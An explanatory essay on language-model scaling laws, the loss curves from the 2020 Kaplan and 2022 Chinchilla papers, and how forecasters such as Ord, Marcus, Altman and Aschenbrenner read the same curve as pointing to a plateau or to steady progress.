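# How one loss curve supports opposite forecasts of AI progress

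## What the loss curve measures and why it can look flat or straight

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, assigns a probability to whatever might come next in a text. Developers train it by adjusting its parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, until it predicts a very large collection of writing well. The loss is a single number that measures how badly the model predicts. It falls as developers use more computing power, and the pattern is so regular that engineers use small training runs to plan large ones.

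Forecasters cite this regularity in arguments about the future of AI, and they can disagree even when they all have the numbers right. Some expect progress to level off because each further improvement takes many times more compute than the last. Others expect the curve to keep its shape, as it has through enormous increases in scale. Still others think the final small reductions in loss matter most.

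### Next-token prediction, loss and perplexity

A model reads text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which made the curve famous, used web text that averaged about 1.4 tokens per word. At every position, the model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to 100 percent. After "The capital of France is", it might give "Paris" 90 percent and spread the rest over the other tokens.

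The penalty for each guess is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty rises from 0.11 at a probability of 90 percent to 0.69 at 50 percent and 4.61 at 1 percent. The average penalty over a long text is the cross-entropy loss, or simply the loss, measured in nats. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) uses bits instead (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A token's penalty in bits is the least space in which someone could use the model to store it without losing information, so predicting text and compressing it are the same task.

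Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, is the same measurement on another scale. It is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among. A loss of 3 means a perplexity of about 20, and a loss of 1.5 about 4.5. "Log-perplexity" is another name for the loss, and the term became common in November 2026, when OpenAI published some of its internal figures. According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, which corresponds to a choice among fewer than three options.

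Two losses are comparable only if they were measured on the same text, cut into tokens in the same way. That 0.99 is not comparable with a loss from the 2020 paper because OpenAI measured it on its own source code, and code is more repetitive than prose. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that scores also shift with the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Longer tokens mean fewer guesses, but each guess is harder.

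Developers measure loss at the end of pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training. The model's parameters start out random. The model predicts a batch of text, a procedure called backpropagation works out how each parameter contributed to the penalty, and the software adjusts all of them slightly to make the real text more probable. It then repeats the process with the next batch. Post-training comes afterwards. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens whatever earned a good result. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by the same Jared Kaplan, now chief science officer of Anthropic, credits post-training with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as assistants. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, gives more weight to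 pretraining and describes the later methods as mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from it. Both can be right, but the loss curve covers only pretraining.

### The power law of 2020

Kaplan and colleagues trained a large number of models on web text, from 768 parameters up to 1.5 billion (leaving out the parameters that merely encode the vocabulary), on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They then asked what the loss depended on. The internal shape of the network hardly mattered. Size, data and compute, meaning the number of arithmetic operations spent on training, mattered a great deal, and each followed a power law as long as the other two were not holding the model back. For compute, spent in the best way they could find, the law was

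L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where L is the loss, C the compute and C₀ a constant that depends on the vocabulary and the tokenizer. It held across eight orders of magnitude.

In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor, which depends on the exponent. With an exponent of −0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, so the loss falls by about 11 percent. The next tenfold increase cuts the remaining loss by another 11 percent. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute, because 2^20 raised to the power 0.05 is 2. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), treats this compute requirement as a sign of very poor scaling.

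It is still an open question why the loss should follow a power law, as *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) acknowledges. The law describes experimental results, and Kaplan and colleagues said it could not hold forever. Language is partly unpredictable, so the loss has to level off above zero.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) also identified a point where its own equations conflict. Its recipe for spending compute put most of any increase into bigger models and little into more data. At large enough scales, this recipe predicted a lower loss than the paper's separate law for data would allow. The two predictions crossed at about 1.7 nats per token and 10^24 operations, give or take a factor of ten, and the researchers conjectured that 1.7 might be roughly the true unpredictability of the text. In 2020 that crossing was still orders of magnitude away. By Forethought's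 figures, GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 operations, which is past even the upper end of that range. Extending the 2020 line to present-day models therefore means using it where the researchers expected it to have failed.

### The 2022 formula and its floor

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, changed both the recipe and the formula. The DeepMind team trained over 400 models, most of them much larger than those in the 2020 study, and found that Kaplan and colleagues had underestimated the value of data. Training normally ends with a long series of ever smaller adjustments, on a schedule fixed in advance. The earlier study used one schedule for every run, so a loss measured partway through a run came from a model that had not yet received its final small adjustments. This made short runs look worse than they needed to, and small amounts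 of data look less useful than they were.

For a tenfold increase in compute, the 2020 recipe called for a model 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow by about the same factor, a little over three. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model of 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on less than a quarter of the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

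The formula that came out of this work has three terms:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A/N^α is the loss added because the model is finite, and it shrinks as the model grows. B/D^β is the loss added because the training text is finite. E is the loss that would remain with an infinite model and infinite data, called the floor or the irreducible loss. In theory, it equals the entropy of the text, the unpredictability that no predictor could remove. If a story introduces a character called Margaret, nothing in the preceding pages may favor Margaret over Helen, so even a perfect predictor would incur some loss on that name. The published value of E was 1.69, which means that a perfect predictor would be as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among about five equally likely tokens.

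The closeness of 1.69 to the 1.7 that Kaplan and colleagues had guessed is little reassurance, because the two numbers come from different text and later fits have changed the 1.69. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the original data points from the colors of the dots in a published chart, fitted the formula again, and found that the original coefficients did not match the data. Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed that this was because their fitting software had averaged the errors instead of summing them and had stopped too early. Rounding in the printed paper made the mismatch worse. The published coefficients implied that the best ratio was about 70 training tokens per parameter, but the corrected fit gives about 20, the ratio the team had used to train Chinchilla itself. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) had already fitted the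 same formula to runs on C4, another collection of web text, with the two exponents set equal.

| Fit | Text | E | A | B | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | MassiveText | 1.69 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | MassiveText | 1.82 | 482.0 | 2,085.4 | 0.348 | 0.366 |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | C4 | 1.87 | 521 | 1,488 | 0.353 | 0.353 |

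With Chinchilla's own size and data put into the first two rows, the printed coefficients give a loss of 1.94, of which 0.25 lies above the floor. The corrected ones give 1.97, of which 0.16 lies above the floor. The correction raises the predicted loss by about 2 percent but reduces the remaining room for improvement by more than a third.

The formula also changes the predicted effect of a tenfold increase in compute. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so C is roughly 6ND. If a developer always splits C optimally between N and D, both penalties shrink in proportion to C raised to the power −αβ/(α+β). That exponent is about −0.15 with the printed values and −0.18 with the corrected ones, so ten times the compute removes about 30 percent of the loss above the floor. For a model at Chinchilla's scale, that is less than 4 percent of the total loss, whereas the 2020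 figure was 11 percent of the total.

Neither law is settled. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Hoffmann formula describes the original runs well when fitted to all of them, but does worse when fitted to small runs and used to forecast larger ones, with errors that grow with the gap in compute. *Skaling* (2026) combines the 2022 exponents with the way the 2020 paper tied size and data together. On one full set of runs, this form roughly halved the error inside the fitted range but only reduced the error on the most distant forecasts from 2.46 to 2.32. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 scaling-law papers, found that differences in formula, training setup and fitting method can lead to significantly different conclusions. Forecasters need a value for E, but no particular value has held up as well as the recommendation to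 grow model and data together.

### One curve on four sets of axes

The 2020 law is still the easiest to draw, because it has no floor. Suppose a model starts with a loss of 3, the exponent is 0.05, and compute grows fourfold every year, the rate Forethought takes from the research group Epoch AI. Over ten years, compute grows by a factor of 4^10, or 2^20. Since 2^20 raised to the power 0.05 is 2, the loss halves to 1.5.

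| Year | Compute (start = 1) | Loss | Fall since previous row | Perplexity | Log₁₀ of compute | Log₁₀ of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.00 | – | 20.1 | 0.0 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 16 | 2.61 | 0.39 | 13.6 | 1.2 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 256 | 2.27 | 0.34 | 9.7 | 2.4 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 1.98 | 0.29 | 7.2 | 3.6 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 65,536 | 1.72 | 0.26 | 5.6 | 4.8 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 1.50 | 0.22 | 4.5 | 6.0 | 0.18 |

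On linear axes, with compute on the horizontal axis and loss on the vertical, the curve drops steeply at the left edge and then runs almost level, so the technology looks as if it has little improvement left. The first eight years bring 85 percent of the total improvement but fit into the leftmost sixteenth of the chart. Across the right half, loss falls only from 1.55 to 1.50.

On a logarithmic compute axis, where each step multiplies compute by the same factor, the steep drop disappears. The curve slopes gently downward and becomes slightly less steep, in line with the falls of 0.39, 0.34, 0.29, 0.26 and 0.22 in the table. A reader of this chart sees progress slowing but not stopping.

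With both axes logarithmic, the line is straight because the logarithm of the loss falls by 0.06 every time the logarithm of compute rises by 1.2, as the last two columns show. Kaplan and colleagues plotted their results this way. It is the best plot for checking whether a power law holds, since any departure shows up as a bend. But it is a poor one for judging whether the returns are good, because steep and shallow power laws both give straight lines, and the choice of scale on each axis can make either look like a diagonal.

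The fourth way to draw the curve puts years on the horizontal axis and keeps the loss on a plain scale. If compute grows by a constant factor each year, this chart has the same gentle slope as the one with a logarithmic compute axis, because equal periods of time represent equal multiples of compute. Progress therefore looks steady over time partly because of the scaling law and partly because of growth in spending on compute. If compute only doubled each year, halving the loss would take twenty years. If developers added the same absolute amount of compute each year, the chart would look like the one with plain scales on both axes, including its steep drop. According to Forethought, which again uses Epoch AI's estimates, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. Effective compute, which counts this gain as if it were extra hardware, therefore grows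 about twelvefold a year. At that rate, the loss would halve in about five and a half years.

The loss in the last row of the table should not be taken literally, because it is below both estimates of the floor, 1.69 and 1.7. If either estimate is right for this text, the curve would have to bend before year ten.

### What people mean by diminishing returns

Much of the disagreement over "diminishing returns" arises because people use the phrase for several different things. In its plainest sense, it describes the slope built into the law. Kaplan and colleagues used it this way in 2020, reasoning that returns diminish because the relations are power laws. Every row of the table shows these diminishing returns, and they would continue even if the law never broke down.

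In a post at Econlib, the economist Scott Sumner linked press reports of disappointing new models to the diminishing value of extra data. The writer Gwern Branwen, who had argued since 2020 that scaling would work, replied in a comment in November 2024 that "the returns have always diminished, right from the start", and that the laboratories had used those power laws to design their models. A result worse than the law predicts would be news. *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, a short note on Branwen's website, defines the phrase as "worse than extrapolation of the known scaling power laws".

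That rule is useful, but Branwen has not always been so strict. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen's essay on GPT-3, says that the increase in size "did not run into diminishing or negative returns". Under the 2020 law, returns had diminished, but the essay was referring to the benefits of scale, which had continued when many people expected them to stop.

People also say "diminishing returns" when they mean that models are nearing the floor. Whether this flattening departs from a forecast depends on the forecaster's formula. If the formula already contains the right floor, the flattening is part of the forecast. If the formula has no floor, or one that is too low, the flattening appears as a shortfall, and as a bend in the line on a chart with two logarithmic axes. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight bend in their own data, where straight lines through the first, middle and last thirds of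 the best runs had different slopes, and they left it for later work. A forecaster cannot tell what caused a bend from the bend alone. Without knowing the floor, they also cannot tell from the loss alone whether a small gain is a small or large share of the improvement that remains.

### From resources to danger

Branwen's comment also lists what might have gone wrong with the models of 2024. The training runs might have failed, or they might have been too small, since ten times GPT-4's compute would bring only a subtle gain and earlier generations had jumped by far more. The models might have trained properly but predicted text less well than expected. They might have predicted text well but stopped improving on tests of reasoning. Or they might have scored well on tests but failed to impress users. Branwen observed that each of these failures would have different causes and different implications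 for the future.

Most forecasts rely on a chain of steps without discussing it. More resources lower the loss, a lower loss raises test scores, higher scores bring economic value, and a system that can do valuable work may also be able to do serious harm. The scaling laws cover only the step from resources to loss. Kaplan and colleagues listed how loss affects performance on useful tasks as a question still to investigate, and warned that "smooth quantitative change can mask major qualitative improvements".

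Every step in a forecast needs a bridging assumption, an unstated premise linking one quantity to the next. Even to get from resources to loss, a forecaster must assume that the fitted law holds beyond the runs that produced it and that someone will keep paying for the compute. To get from loss to test scores, the forecaster assumes that better prediction of ordinary text leads to more correct answers at a known rate, regardless of what post-training adds. Getting from scores to economic value requires assuming that the tests resemble work someone would pay for. Anyone who treats a falling loss as a warning assumes that dangerous abilities arrive in some reliable order as it falls.

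## The case that the curve points to a plateau

The argument from the loss curve to a plateau uses three assumptions: a model's value is roughly proportional to the fall in its loss, the inputs will stop growing, and nothing else can make models better. If the last two hold, progress ends regardless of what a lower loss is worth. If only the first holds, progress is expensive but continues for as long as someone pays for it. The best-known skeptics argue strongly for some of these assumptions and openly reject others.

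### Ord's price of accuracy

Toby Ord's *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, January 2025) begins with an OpenAI chart of how accurately o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, solved problems from a mathematics competition for elite high school students. Accuracy rises in a straight line, but the compute axis is logarithmic, so each equal gain requires multiplying compute by the same factor. Computer scientists usually consider a problem intractable, at least with the method being used, if linear gains require exponentially growing resources. Ord compares the pattern to brute force, where a program tries every possible solution in turn.

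The GPT models fit the same description. By Ord's figures, GPT-2 took 4 × 10^21 operations, GPT-3 took 3 × 10^23 and GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25. Each generation used about 70 times as much compute as the one before and was plainly better. Ord objects that 70 times the resources should visibly improve anything, and that in most fields people would see the need for such increases as proof that an approach was failing.

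Ord then turns the 2020 scaling law upside down. Loss measures error, so its reciprocal can serve as a measure of accuracy, a = 1/L. Since loss is proportional to C^−0.05, accuracy is proportional to C^0.05, the twentieth root of compute. Solving for compute gives

C = k · a^20

where k is a constant. A 10 percent gain in accuracy takes about 6.7 times the compute, and a doubling takes about a million times. The same steps give exponents of 11 for data and 13 for parameters, which Ord jokes that readers could mistake for footnote markers. In theory, computer scientists count a problem as tractable if its cost grows as a fixed power, but the powers they meet in practice are rarely above 3. The bend that Hoffmann and colleagues saw in their own results makes matters worse, in Ord's view, because compute then has to grow faster than any fixed power of accuracy.

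Better algorithms do not change this exponent. Ord treats their threefold yearly saving in compute as a change in the constant k, which reduces the compute needed for every level of accuracy but not the multiple of compute needed to double accuracy. This describes the law correctly but understates the effect of a constant that keeps falling. If the threefold annual gain continued while compute stayed fixed, the loss under the 2020 law would halve in less than thirteen years.

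The exponent of 20 also depends on measuring accuracy from a loss of zero, which no model can reach. If accuracy is instead defined as the reciprocal of the loss above the floor, doubling it takes about 50 to 90 times the compute, or roughly one GPT generation, under either the original or the corrected fit of the 2022 formula. Under Ord's definition and the 2020 law, one generation's increase in compute raises accuracy by only 24 percent. Both calculations are sound, and there is no special reason to treat either measure as a model's value.

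### What Ord expects to happen

Ord's essay describes the laws as evidence of "poor but predictable scaling, rather than impressive scaling", but it accepts that progress over time has been impressive and does not conclude that AI is about to stall. Developers achieved this progress by increasing their spending very quickly. Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, two early believers in scaling, were impressed because they saw how much more developers could spend. A big company could afford even thousands of times the compute of the largest experiment at that point, and the possible reward included replacing more than half of all human labor.

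Ord therefore rejects the assumption that value is proportional to the fall in loss. Real-world impact "may scale much better" than the technical measures, and if profits grow faster than costs, each training run can pay for the next. Models might also become good enough to improve their own algorithms. The human brain learns without an internet's worth of text, which suggests that far more efficient methods exist. Someone who found one could run it in data centers the industry has already built.

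Ord sounded more pessimistic in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin of the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours. Ord said that developers had already halved the error once with a million times the compute and could do it again with another millionfold increase, but "if you want to halve it another time, probably it's game over". Those two further halvings would take about a trillion times the compute. The remark is about what developers can afford, and it leaves open how capable a model would be after the next halving.

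*The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), a February exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, contains Ord's most precise forecast. Ord is "generally neutral" on whether the loss laws will keep holding. Even if they do, adding more chips could bring fewer useful abilities, and Ord thinks this is already happening in pretraining. New methods might take over as old ones yield less, making long-term progress a series of stacked S-curves, as with Moore's law, but nobody can count on a new method arriving in time. Overall, Ord estimates that the boost AI has received from scaling since 2020 will weaken by about half.

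Ben West asked in the same thread whether value might grow as fast as cost. OpenAI had published charts in which its compute and revenue both tripled each year. Ord accepted the figures but doubted that the increase in compute had caused the increase in revenue. If it had, the exponent linking revenue to compute would have to be almost exactly 1, compared with 0.05 for loss, and stay there despite changes in technology, customers and competition. Ord thought it more likely that growing revenue had paid for the compute.

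### Trends that stop without warning

Some computer scientists made a different argument in 2024. They said that users don't care about loss but want models to do things earlier models could not, and that no fitted formula predicts the scale at which a new ability will appear. They also argued that if models mostly learn tasks already represented in their training text, more text will eventually stop helping because it will contain no new tasks.

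Earlier technologies show how suddenly a trend can end. Processor clock speeds stopped rising in the 2000s, when manufacturers decided that further increases cost too much and achieved little because other parts of the computer had become the bottleneck. Aircraft speeds leveled off in the 1970s as buyers came to value fuel efficiency more than speed. Commercial decisions helped end both trends, and neither trend line gave any sign that it would end.

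Developers of language models had similar reasons to change course. Good text was getting harder to find and more expensive, partly because copyright holders wanted payment. Much of YouTube's 150 billion minutes of video has little usable speech, so transcripts of all of it would come to well under the 15 trillion tokens that Meta had used to train Llama 3. Customers also wanted cheaper models more than bigger ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o cost a quarter as much as GPT-4 and was at least as good. Training compute could still grow, since a small model needs longer training to match a large one.

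This is a strong argument against treating the scaling law as a guarantee, but it also weakens the case for a plateau. If loss is nearly irrelevant to what users want, a flattening loss curve cannot show that useful abilities are leveling off. The examples of clock speeds and aircraft show only that a trend can end without warning, and they were chosen because their trends ended.

### Marcus's wall

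The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the best-known forecast of a plateau in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, a March 2022 essay in the magazine Nautilus. He wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits in deep learning" and called the scaling laws "mere observations that might not hold forever". He also argued that predicting words is not the same as understanding them. When he and the computer scientist Ernie Davis gave GPT-3 a story about someone who pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, the model had the person drink it and die. Marcus cited research in which larger models had begun to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, and he recommended combining neural networks with symbol manipulation, the rule-based processing used in algebra and ordinary software.

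Two years later, Marcus, in *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*, objected to Ethan Mollick's claim that the capabilities of language models were doubling every 5 to 14 months. Marcus pointed out that the study behind the claim had measured how quickly the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance was falling. It was halving about every eight months, but that does not directly measure how fast the best performance was rising. Mollick had made an optimistic bridging assumption by treating a gain in efficiency as a gain in ability.

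Marcus's own evidence was weaker. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, scores jumped from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and again to GPT-4, but GPT-4 Turbo did only slightly better than GPT-4. Marcus acknowledged that a test with a maximum of 100 percent must level off near the top. Scores on a word puzzle, where models were still far from the maximum, also rose sharply with GPT-4 and modestly after it. But neither comparison accounted for the models' compute, so a small gain could mean that returns had worsened or that OpenAI had not made the next seventyfold increase in compute. Marcus concluded that the "wall that I once warned about, in 2022, may finally be approaching."

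By November 2024, Marcus had stopped hedging. After press reports that OpenAI's next model was a disappointment, he wrote in *CONFIRMED* that "scaling is running out". He also predicted that language models would become a commodity, that "price wars will keep revenue low", that profits would be elusive, and that the financial bubble might burst quickly. In 2025, he wrote in *Scaling is over, the bubble may be deflating, LLMs still can’t reason* that scaling "has run out (like I said it would)".

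Marcus got more ridicule than argument in reply. He says that Sam Altman of OpenAI alluded to a "mediocre deep learning skeptic", Greg Brockman mocked the essay's title, and Yann LeCun, then at Meta, wrote that deep learning was not hitting a wall. Gwern Branwen replied to Scott Sumner at Econlib that developers had planned for diminishing returns all along, and that argument also applies to Marcus.

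### Exponential data for rare concepts

A reader who commented on Marcus's April post thought a new paper, *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024), made the case better than the charts did. The paper examined how often a concept has to appear in a model's training data before the model handles it well. It covered 34 models that work with images and text. Ten were versions of CLIP, which matches pictures to descriptions, and 24 generated pictures.

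The researchers took 4,029 concepts from 27 standard tests and counted how many image-caption pairs in the training data included each concept in both the image and the caption. They found that each tenfold increase in a concept's frequency went with a roughly constant gain in score. The pattern held when they removed the 50 million training examples most similar to the tests, and it also appeared in models trained entirely on synthetic images and captions.

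The web makes this difficult because most concepts rarely appear there. More than two-thirds of those in the study appeared with almost negligible frequency. For a further test, the team collected 130,000 pictures of 290 especially rare concepts, including the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Across 40 versions of CLIP, accuracy on these pictures was up to 20 percentage points lower than on ImageNet, a standard set of pictures.

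The study fills a gap in Ord's argument by measuring accuracy on tasks instead of taking the reciprocal of loss. But it mainly compares common concepts with rare ones, and a better learner might learn more from the same few examples. There is a hint of this in the test of rare concepts, where the larger models seemed to be closing the gap with ImageNet. The study also didn't test language models, so applying its result to them requires another assumption.

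### Which assumptions the skeptics defend

The newest version of the case comes from Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), in which a panel of experts assesses the field every five years. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, the panel found in November 2026 that scaling was running short of new high-quality data and that compute for the most advanced models cost too much. The panel forecast a plateau in scaling but expected progress to continue through smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

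| Source of the argument | Value is proportional to the fall in loss | Inputs stop growing | No other route to improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Rejected | Argued: exponential growth cannot last | Left open |
| Skeptics citing halted trends | Rejected | Argued for data, not for compute | Argued only against synthetic data |
| Marcus | Rejected | Argued from cost and missing profits | Asserted for language models, rejected for AI in general |
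| Udandarao and colleagues | Not addressed | Argued in part: rare concepts are scarce on the web | Left open |
| AI100 panel | Not addressed | Argued from data and cost | Rejected |

The skeptics mostly argue that inputs are limited. Ord denies that value is proportional to the fall in loss, though his twentieth power could easily be read as implying it. A forecast that AI as a whole will level off also assumes that there is no other route to improvement, which nobody in the table shows.

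A forecast by CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, shows how the assumption fails. CSET extrapolated the success rate of AI-written computer programs from the cost of the compute. Raising the budget from $10 million to $100 million had lifted the rate from about 65 to 75 percent. On that trend, a billion dollars would bring only about 80 percent, and a trillion dollars 90 percent. But the best recorded result already exceeded those figures, because users had found better ways to apply existing models. Even if spending more on compute did bring diminishing returns, the forecast could underestimate what programmers would soon be able to do.

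Developers had found that models bigger than GPT-4 brought disappointing gains, and in the interview for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin said that those who had predicted pretraining was hitting a wall had probably been right. But he thought people who were pessimistic about AI progress in general had "probably on balance been wrong", because developers found other things to scale. Ord agreed that this had happened but doubted that the new methods would bring the same kind of benefits, since a company that gets its gains from longer reasoning has to pay for them every time someone uses the model.

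### How the dated forecasts turned out

The 2022 suggestion that deep learning was already near its limits was wrong. GPT-4 appeared a year later, and Marcus called it "vastly better than GPT-3". When he wrote in 2024 that the wall might "finally" be approaching, he implicitly conceded that it had not been there in 2022. He later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The essay did make that narrower claim, and no later model has refuted it, since developers have added much besides scale. But the title was about deep learning as a whole, and the essay reported that scaling was faltering on several abilities, including reasoning.

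The forecasts of 2024 and 2025 were also wrong if they meant that the abilities of language models would level off. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, with the help of Anthropic's Claude. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that only a week earlier forecasters had expected a proof in 2035. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but stressed that Alpöge had guided the work for months and that AGI had not arrived. Both points are compatible with rapid progress. If language models had stopped improving in 2024, Claude could hardly have contributed so much to the proof two years later.

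Marcus's economic forecasts did better. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) reported on November 13 that prices had fallen, competition had increased and profits remained elusive, as he had predicted. His prediction of low revenue was wrong, at least for OpenAI, whose revenue tripled each year by figures Ord accepted. Marcus also admitted that high valuations had lasted "a *lot* longer than I expected". He cited a 29 percent fall in Nvidia's share price over six months as a sign that the bubble was finally bursting, two years after he had warned that it might burst quickly.

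Ord's main forecast is still unresolved. In the February 2026 thread with Tremlett, he expected "a bit of slowdown this year, though not necessarily much", and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He also warned that reinforcement learning mainly improves skills whose results a computer can verify, so benchmarks would overstate progress on other skills. Mathematical proof is one of the verifiable skills, so the Riemann result is a poor guide to how fast AI is improving at skills that are harder to verify.

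## The case that the curve points to steady progress

People who expect steady progress use the same scaling law as the skeptics and accept most of the same arithmetic. For years, using many times more compute has produced better models, and they expect this to continue. Since each increase costs far more than the last, they also have to explain why anyone would keep paying for more compute.

### Altman's three observations

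Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, briefly made the case for steady progress in *Three Observations* (2025). He wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", chiefly compute and data. He also wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, and that lower prices lead to much more use. Because he considered the social and economic value of steadily rising intelligence "super-exponential in nature", he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

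The claim about the logarithm describes the diminishing returns that Toby Ord complains about. If raising a budget from $1 million to $10 million buys one unit of intelligence, the next unit costs another $90 million and the one after that $900 million. Altman calls the scaling laws "accurate over many orders of magnitude". Ord agreed on 80,000 Hours that the law holds over that range, but called it "a pretty bad scaling relationship".

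The two men's measures are also closely related. Taking logarithms of both sides of the 2020 law gives

−log L = 0.05 · log C + constant

so if intelligence means the negative logarithm of the loss, it rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute, as Altman says. Ord's accuracy was 1/L, and this measure is the logarithm of that. Over a millionfold increase in compute, it rises by six equal steps, one for each factor of ten. Ord's accuracy doubles, and its sixth step is nearly twice as large as its first. The optimist's measure is slightly the less generous of the two, so Altman's optimism has to come from his claims about price and value.

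The claim that prices fall tenfold a year is a strong one. At that rate, the same money buys a thousand times as much after three years, compared with four times as much under Moore's law, which Altman gives as a doubling every 18 months. Altman's example is that the price per token fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. But Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, put that price cut at sixfold for the text a user sends and fourfold for the text the model writes. Aschenbrenner had a better example in Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which performed at or somewhat below GPT-4's level for between a 57th and an 85th of GPT-4's original price. Lower prices matter to the forecast because they bring in customers, whose money can help pay for the next model, though they don't make the best model any better.

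For investment to keep making sense, value has to grow at least as fast as cost. Suppose each equal step in intelligence costs ten times as much as the last. If each step doubles the value, value grows exponentially, but the ratio of value to cost falls fivefold each time. "Super-exponential" growth means that the multiplier keeps rising, say from twofold to fivefold to twentyfold, until it exceeds any fixed increase in cost. Altman's forecast of continuing investment depends on value growing this way, and he gives no figures to support it. He also suggests that AI may resemble the transistor, whose benefits spread so widely that people hardly think about transistor companies. In that case, society could gain enormously while the companies that must pay for the next model collect only a small share.

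### Planning for diminishing returns

In a post at Econlib, Scott Sumner imagined someone who absorbs ten well-chosen economics books and then reads a hundred more. He doubted this person would know even twice as much economics. Altman's logarithm implies something similar, since going from ten books to 110 is only about one more tenfold increase.

Gwern Branwen replied that returns had diminished from the start, and compared AI with computing in general. Engineers sent astronauts to the moon with less total compute than a browser now uses to animate a tab's icon, yet computers matter far more today. The average operation achieves much less than it did in 1969, but Moore's law continued, and computers now perform so many more operations that their total value has grown.

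Branwen also suspected that Sumner and the AI researchers he had talked to meant different things by "more data". Sumner might reasonably have pictured 10 or 50 percent more, while the researchers meant something like ten times as much. The researchers had already measured how slowly the gains came. A developer who trusts the law can estimate the gain from a training run before paying for it, and so can budget for diminishing returns.

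The comparison with Moore's law is less reassuring when it comes to budgets. Moore's law made each operation cheaper, so buyers of computers got exponential growth in computing power without exponential budgets. Aschenbrenner estimates that Moore's law in its best years delivered 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude per decade (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten). The compute used to train leading models has grown by about half an order of magnitude per year, or five per decade, and he attributes the difference mainly to enormous investment. If budgets stopped growing, compute would grow at a fraction of that rate.

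### Counting orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner's essay, the first chapter of his series *Situational Awareness*, is the best-known example of a forecast made by counting orders of magnitude. The method treats each tenfold increase in effective compute as an equal step in ability. The forecaster counts the steps between two past models, notes how much better the later one is, and estimates how many steps the coming years will bring.

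Aschenbrenner measured progress against the jump from GPT-2, which he compared to a preschooler, to GPT-4, which he compared to a smart high schooler.

| Orders of magnitude | GPT-2 to GPT-4 (2019–2023) | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5 to 4 | 2 to 3 |
| Better algorithms | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Effective compute | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess about 5 |

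He expected compute and algorithms each to contribute about half an order of magnitude a year. That adds up to four orders of magnitude in four years, so his best guess of five assumes that at least one of them improves faster than its trend. He argued that another jump as large as the last would probably produce models that outperform PhDs. He thought it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models could do the work of an AI researcher, and he said this required only "believing in straight lines on a graph".

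He also expected large gains from what he called unhobbling, which means helping a model use abilities it already has, through post-training, step-by-step reasoning, tools and other methods. In tests by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, GPT-4 scored 5 percent on a set of practical tasks straight after pretraining. It scored 20 percent with the post-training it had at release, and nearly 40 percent with later post-training, tools and supporting software. The pretrained model was the same throughout, so the gains came without any fall in pretraining loss.

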